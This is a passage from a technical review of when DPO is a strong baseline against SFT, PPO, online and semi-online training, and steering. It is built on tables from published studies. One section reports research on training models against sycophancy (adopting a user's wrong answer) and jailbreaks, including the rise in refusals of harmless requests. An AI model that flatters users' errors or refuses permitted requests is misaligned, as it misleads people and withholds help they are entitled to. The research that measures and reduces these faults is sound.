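For a behaviour with a definite right outcome, it helps to decide before training how large a drop is acceptable and to use enough prompts to detect it. The refusal experiment used about 65 test prompts, which gives a standard error of up to 6 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a fall of 41 points but too large to detect one of 5 reliably. With 400 prompts, the standard error is at most 2.5 points. Since the damage in that experiment took about a dozen updates, the first test should come within the first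 few updates.

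## When offline preference optimisation is a strong baseline

A baseline is a simpler method that researchers compare with a new one to see whether the new one is better. DPO is a common choice because it takes little compute and is well known. But DPO is easy to beat when it is set up badly, so the result of the comparison depends heavily on its setup.

### What a fair comparison needs

Offline preference optimisation and the method compared with it should start from the same model and learn from the same prompts and judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) met this condition in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which compared offline with online training. They fitted a reward model to the same pairs that offline DPO used, started from the same SFT model, and used the DPO loss for both offline and online training. If the other method uses an answer checker or a stronger judge, that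 checker or judge should also label the DPO pairs.

The two responses in a pair should differ in the behaviour that the rival method targets. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, where they trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers. In their data, the preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Each DPO row below adds a change to the row before it, and the helpfulness scores are relative to a published model.

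| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

The share of safe answers under DPO ranged from 55% to 96%, depending on how the model and data were prepared. A rival method that reached 75% would beat DPO in the second row and lose clearly to it in the fifth. The last filter also reduced helpfulness, because it removed the pairs of two safe responses, which were the only pairs that taught the model to prefer the more helpful answer.

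Both methods also need a search over their settings, which for DPO means at least β and the learning rate. Without this search, a method can score much lower than it could, as Xu and colleagues' results with PPO show. Their first version of PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises, while the SFT model solved 38.6%. Normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO for summarisation, and it scored well above the figures in earlier papers.

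Researchers should choose the checkpoint by measuring the behaviour they care about on held-out prompts. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), a study of training models towards particular human values, the DPO baseline uses the checkpoint with the best reward margin, while a baseline that edits the model's hidden states uses the layer that shifts the model's answers most. Selecting by reward margin puts DPO at a disadvantage, because the margin can keep growing while the answers get worse.

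The comparison of final scores should control for length and formatting. In Li's experiments on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model with no further training scored 10.7% when its answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% under a more lenient rule. A method can therefore score much higher under the strict rule just by teaching the format. The comparison should also include skills that neither method targets, preferably at settings where both have changed the target behaviour by a similar amount.

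### Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses

SFT on y⁺ is the most natural alternative to DPO because it uses the same data without y⁻. The rejected response is most useful once SFT has stopped helping. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made its reasoning model worse, but using the same texts as preferred responses, paired with much worse rejected ones, improved it. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled tests.

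When the demonstrations are much better than the model's own answers, SFT may be enough. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K using SFT, DPO and online RL. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs sampled from the model. The online RL method was a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

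| Model size | Before | SFT | DPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | |
| 7 billion (adapters) | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more from imitating the reference solutions than from comparisons of its own attempts. The largest model already solved three quarters of the problems, and imitating the solutions added almost nothing to its score, while DPO added eight points. This fits the idea that y⁻ matters more as the model's own responses approach the quality of the demonstrations.

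The evidence is weak, however. Li used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for SFT and DPO, but SFT often needs a higher one. Answers also had to follow the strict format to count as correct, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter SFT model's measured accuracy by 3.9 points. Li trained only adapters at the largest size, but this probably does not explain the reversal, since adapters and full training gave similar results at 3 billion parameters.

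Preference pairs also seem to be a poor way to teach facts. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model with 14 preference datasets. The best dataset raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3 and the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8. The factual knowledge score started at 55.4 and stayed within a point of that with every dataset. Good demonstrations are the more natural choice when the model lacks the information it needs.

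A rejected response y⁻ adds almost nothing if it is a fresh, unjudged sample from the current model, as in Pan and colleagues' online experiments. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected update as SFT. To be useful, a rejected response therefore has to contain information about what was wrong.

### Early comparisons with PPO

The first careful comparisons of offline preference optimisation with online RL appeared in 2024 and used PPO as the online method. Ivison and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same five datasets, each capped at 60,908 pairs. Scores are averages over six kinds of skill, and the starting model scored 56.8.

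| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic-HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average, whereas changing the dataset moved the DPO score by as much as 6.3 points. PPO had its largest advantage in coding (2.9 points) and was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

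Xu and colleagues found larger differences. With Llama-2-7B on Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was much wider when they trained Code Llama 34B to write programs. The APPS figures are the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

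| Training | APPS | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

After one epoch of DPO, the model often wrote meaningless code. The correct and incorrect programs both came from the dataset, so the starting model may have been unlikely to write either, and training could have shifted probability to outputs worse than both. Xu and colleagues report no log-probabilities that would confirm this. The run failed, scoring zero, so it is a poor measure of what a well-tuned DPO run could achieve. They did most of their tuning on PPO, and their DPO tests mainly varied the data.

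### The argument from coverage

DPO lacks PPO's penalty on responses sampled from the current model, so it can produce models that PPO would avoid. For example, a dataset might compare responses A and B but never include a third response, C. Training might then produce either of two models.

| Response | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (y⁺) | 0.50 | 0.891 | 0.09 |
| B (y⁻) | 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.01 |
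| C (unseen) | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| Margin | 0 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.36 | 3.86 |

Both models make A nine times as likely as B, so their DPO losses are equal. The RLHF objective distinguishes them through the KL divergence, and would favour model 2 only if the reward model scored C much higher than A. Xu and colleagues use a similar example to prove that every solution PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that some models PPO would never produce also minimise it.

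*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how much of the response space the reference model must cover. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most the order of C · √ε, where C is the largest possible value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). For DPO, this maximum is taken over every possible model π, while for online RL it is taken only over models within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

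DPO's C is far larger than the online C. A model could put all its probability on any one response, so DPO's C is at least one divided by the probability of the reference model's least likely response. A single 500-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.5 already makes it at least about 10¹⁵⁰. The online C is smaller because the KL penalty rules out models that put all their probability on such unlikely responses. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence from the reference model after RLHF cannot exceed 2R/β.

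Such a bound describes the worst case. A low DPO loss guarantees little by itself, but the bound doesn't show that ordinary runs end badly. The guarantee for online RL is also limited, because a model with a small KL divergence can still make a few rare responses far more likely.

To test the explanation, Song and colleagues added the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), still trains on the stored pairs but also samples from the current model and penalises the KL divergence on those samples. The new samples need no labels, so any benefit comes from the penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO still scored below published results for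 PPO on the summaries, so weak control of the divergence probably explains only part of the gap.

Offline preference optimisation can also improve a model by moving probability to responses outside the preference pairs. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a response's logit is the inner product of its features with two trainable weights. All three start with a probability of ⅓. Suppose the response with features (1, 0) is the best, but the pairs only compare the other two, with (½, ½) as the preferred response y⁺ and (0, 1) as y⁻. Training until the margin is 2 raises the probability of the best response to 0.87 and lowers y⁺ to 0.12 and y⁻ to 0.02. The best response gains because training on the pairs raises the first weight relative to the second. DPO can therefore do well with incomplete coverage if the features that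 separate y⁺ from y⁻ also point towards better answers.

### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to a set of preference pairs contains no more information about human preferences than the pairs do, and that sampling from the language model adds none. They prove that offline and online training should reach the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions and the optimisation is exact. In their summarisation experiments, however, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst.

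Extra training did not explain the gap between online and offline DPO, because online DPO did better with an equal number of updates. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, even when all the original pairs came from the SFT model.

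Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone giving directions must know the right turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from relatively few pairs, and online training then searches for responses that satisfy it. DPO has to use the same pairs to learn which token is right at every step, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

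Ordinary reward models ranked held-out preference pairs more accurately than language models trained to serve as their own reward models, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model as large as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

If the explanation is right, online training should gain little when judging a response is as hard as writing one. On two-word summaries, an online round raised the offline model's win rate by only about one percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order, the online round gave no improvement. A judge would have to know every reference summary to compute that score, and anyone who knew them could write them out.

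These tests fit other explanations too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage argument also predicts a small gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to provide useful feedback. In either case, offline DPO should compete best when answers are short or nobody can build a judge more reliable than the preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage in tasks that require long plans.

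### Between offline and online training

A developer can choose a schedule between sampling once and sampling at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. It kept the starting weights in the offline runs. It received new weights after every training update in the online runs, and after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the "semi-online" runs. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO.

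An automatic checker labelled solutions to mathematics problems, and a reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as judge, and the ArenaHard score with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
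| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2. This was a fairly demanding test, because the offline pairs came from the starting model and used the same source of labels as the online pairs. In mathematics, updating the weights of the model that generates responses every 100 training updates was enough to match online training. Training with the same interval was too unstable on the user prompts, where 32 updates already covered the whole prompt set.

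Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. GRPO did better on ArenaHard and worse on AlpacaEval 2, and the small differences in mathematics were within the margin of error. Much of the advantage that papers attribute to RL may therefore come from using fresh responses sampled during training, rather than from the RL loss. This agrees with what Tajwar and colleagues found with smaller models. A new online method should also have semi-online DPO as a baseline, because a win over offline DPO could come from the sampling alone.

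The online runs had side effects. Training only on the user prompts lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, and answers tended to grow longer. In mathematics, the entropy of the model's predictions fell sharply in every online and semi-online run. Entropy appeared stable under offline DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured it there on responses from the starting model, so a fall in the trained model would not have shown up. Adding an SFT term to online and semi-online DPO brought no benefit, which they attribute to y⁺ losing little probability in these runs.

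Results on one benchmark can exaggerate the value of online training. In Li's runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, online RL led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, the benchmark it trained for. On the harder MATH benchmark, online RL ranked fourth of five methods, which all scored nearly the same.

### The place of DPO in open recipes

Many current open models use DPO as one stage alongside online RL. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks with checkable answers, and Olmo 3 follows the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026), which traces how post-training changes several open models, reports that Apertus 1.5 went through RL, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. The study also includes a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to RL.

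It matters to developers whether DPO still helps when RL comes before or after it, and comparing DPO with RL doesn't answer this. A useful test is to remove the DPO stage and measure the final model. Scores taken immediately after DPO can mislead, as they did for length control in Olmo 3. Side effects can also survive later training. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 became more likely to give in to mistaken users after DPO, and that this persisted through RL.

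Offline training alone is still attractive when each sample is expensive to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that researches questions over many steps and is trained with DPO instead of online RL. The SFT model attempts each task several times. Each of the two best attempts is paired with each of the two worst, and a pair is kept only if the preferred attempt has a strictly higher score, so each task yields up to four pairs. This gave about 21,000 pairs without any sampling during training.

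### Methods aimed at one behaviour

DPO is also a natural baseline for methods that target a single fault, because a developer can often produce the preferred and rejected responses by changing the prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed test. In that paper, sycophancy means adopting a user's wrong answer, and a jailbreak is text around a harmful request that gets the model to comply.

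Their methods train a model to respond to a prompt with such a cue as it would without the cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses SFT to teach the model to repeat its clean-prompt answer when the cue is present. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's hidden states on the prompt with the cue to match those on the clean prompt. For DPO, y⁺ was the model's reply to the clean prompt and y⁻ was its reply to the prompt with the cue. DPO and BCT therefore learned from the same target responses, and comparing them also tests whether y⁻ adds anything to SFT.

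The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

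DPO was the best of the three methods for the smallest model but the weakest for the other models. It also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic. It changed ordinary MMLU accuracy by at most 1.5 points in either direction.

The pairs may explain much of this. A model that already resists the user's suggestion gives the same answer with and without the cue, so y⁺ and y⁻ agree and the label carries no information about sycophancy. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 86% of the time and Gemma 2 2B only 49%. Irpan and colleagues don't mention filtering out sycophancy pairs with matching answers. Such pairs resemble those in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where training on pairs of two refusals made models refuse less. This explanation is a guess, since Irpan and colleagues report no log-probabilities, but retraining on only the pairs with different answers would test it.

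Irpan and colleagues did filter the jailbreak data this way. They kept only prompts that the model refused without the jailbreak and answered with it, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. DPO did much better here. The figures below average two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Successful attacks: before | DPO | BCT | Harmless requests answered: before | DPO | BCT |
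|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 93.8 | 73.8 | 75.5 |

DPO blocked more attacks than BCT on three of the five models and about as many on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also refused slightly more harmless requests on every model. Most of these differences in refusals are uncertain because the harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, but the ten-point gap on Gemma 3 27B is less uncertain. ACT blocked fewer attacks and refused fewer harmless requests. With ACT, 38.1% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, and the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests.

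Part of the over-refusal comes from Irpan and colleagues choosing the final runs by a combined score for safety and willingness to answer. Some BCT settings led to fewer refusals but were slightly less safe. Comparing DPO and BCT at the same refusal rate would show more clearly which has the better trade-off. The baseline was also only partly tuned, since the search covered the learning rate and the paper gives no value for β.

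Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training its weights, by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states as it generates text. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares steering with DPO for making a model rely on the text in its prompt. On 137 questions, the share of answers that followed the text was 46.7% before any change, 58.4% with the best steering strength and 75.9% after DPO, so steering achieved 40% of DPO's gain. When the prompt asked the model to follow the text, the share was 55.5%. Adding steering to that prompt raised it to 60.6%, which was not a significant improvement over the prompt alone.

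With 137 questions, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so DPO's lead is clear but the order of steering and prompting is uncertain. Steering had few side effects on these questions. At a moderate strength, it corrected the answers to 10.2% of them and made none worse. Steering is therefore a reasonable first choice when a partial improvement is enough, or when the developer needs to switch the change on and off.

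Methods for training a model's character often include DPO. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a larger model writes y⁺ under instructions to show certain traits, and y⁻ comes from the model in training. The instructions do not appear in the training data, so the model has to learn to show the traits without them. The loss adds a KL penalty and an SFT term to DPO. *Open Character Training* shows that DPO can be useful for shaping character, but it does not compare DPO with another method.

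There are still few comparisons of this kind. The results from Irpan and colleagues are based on one way of building pairs, and the steering results are based on a small set of questions, so neither is enough to establish whether specialised methods are generally better than DPO.

### Conditions that favour DPO

DPO should be a strong baseline when the two responses in each pair differ clearly in the target behaviour, the model already produces good answers some of the time, and the stored responses resemble the model's own. Its advantage over SFT should be greatest when imitating y⁺ no longer helps. Online methods should gain least over DPO when answers are short, sampling takes a lot of compute, or no judge is more reliable than the stored labels. If a specialised method still outperforms DPO under these conditions, with both methods tuned, it probably contributes something that the preference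 pairs alone do not provide.

Some wins over DPO reveal little about the new method:

- The rival trained on fresh samples with a reward model or checker, while DPO used old pairs from other models. Semi-online DPO with the same judge is the relevant baseline.

- Many of the DPO pairs contained two responses of the same kind, such as two refusals or two correct answers. The experiment then mainly tests the data.

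- DPO ran with a default β, or its output collapsed. Neither result says how a tuned run would compare.

- The same reward model supplied the training labels and the final scores, or the rival's answers were longer. A different judge with length control may reverse the order.

- The comparison covered one model size and one benchmark. On GSM8K, DPO was 5.3 points behind SFT at 1.5 billion parameters and 7.4 points ahead at 7 billion.
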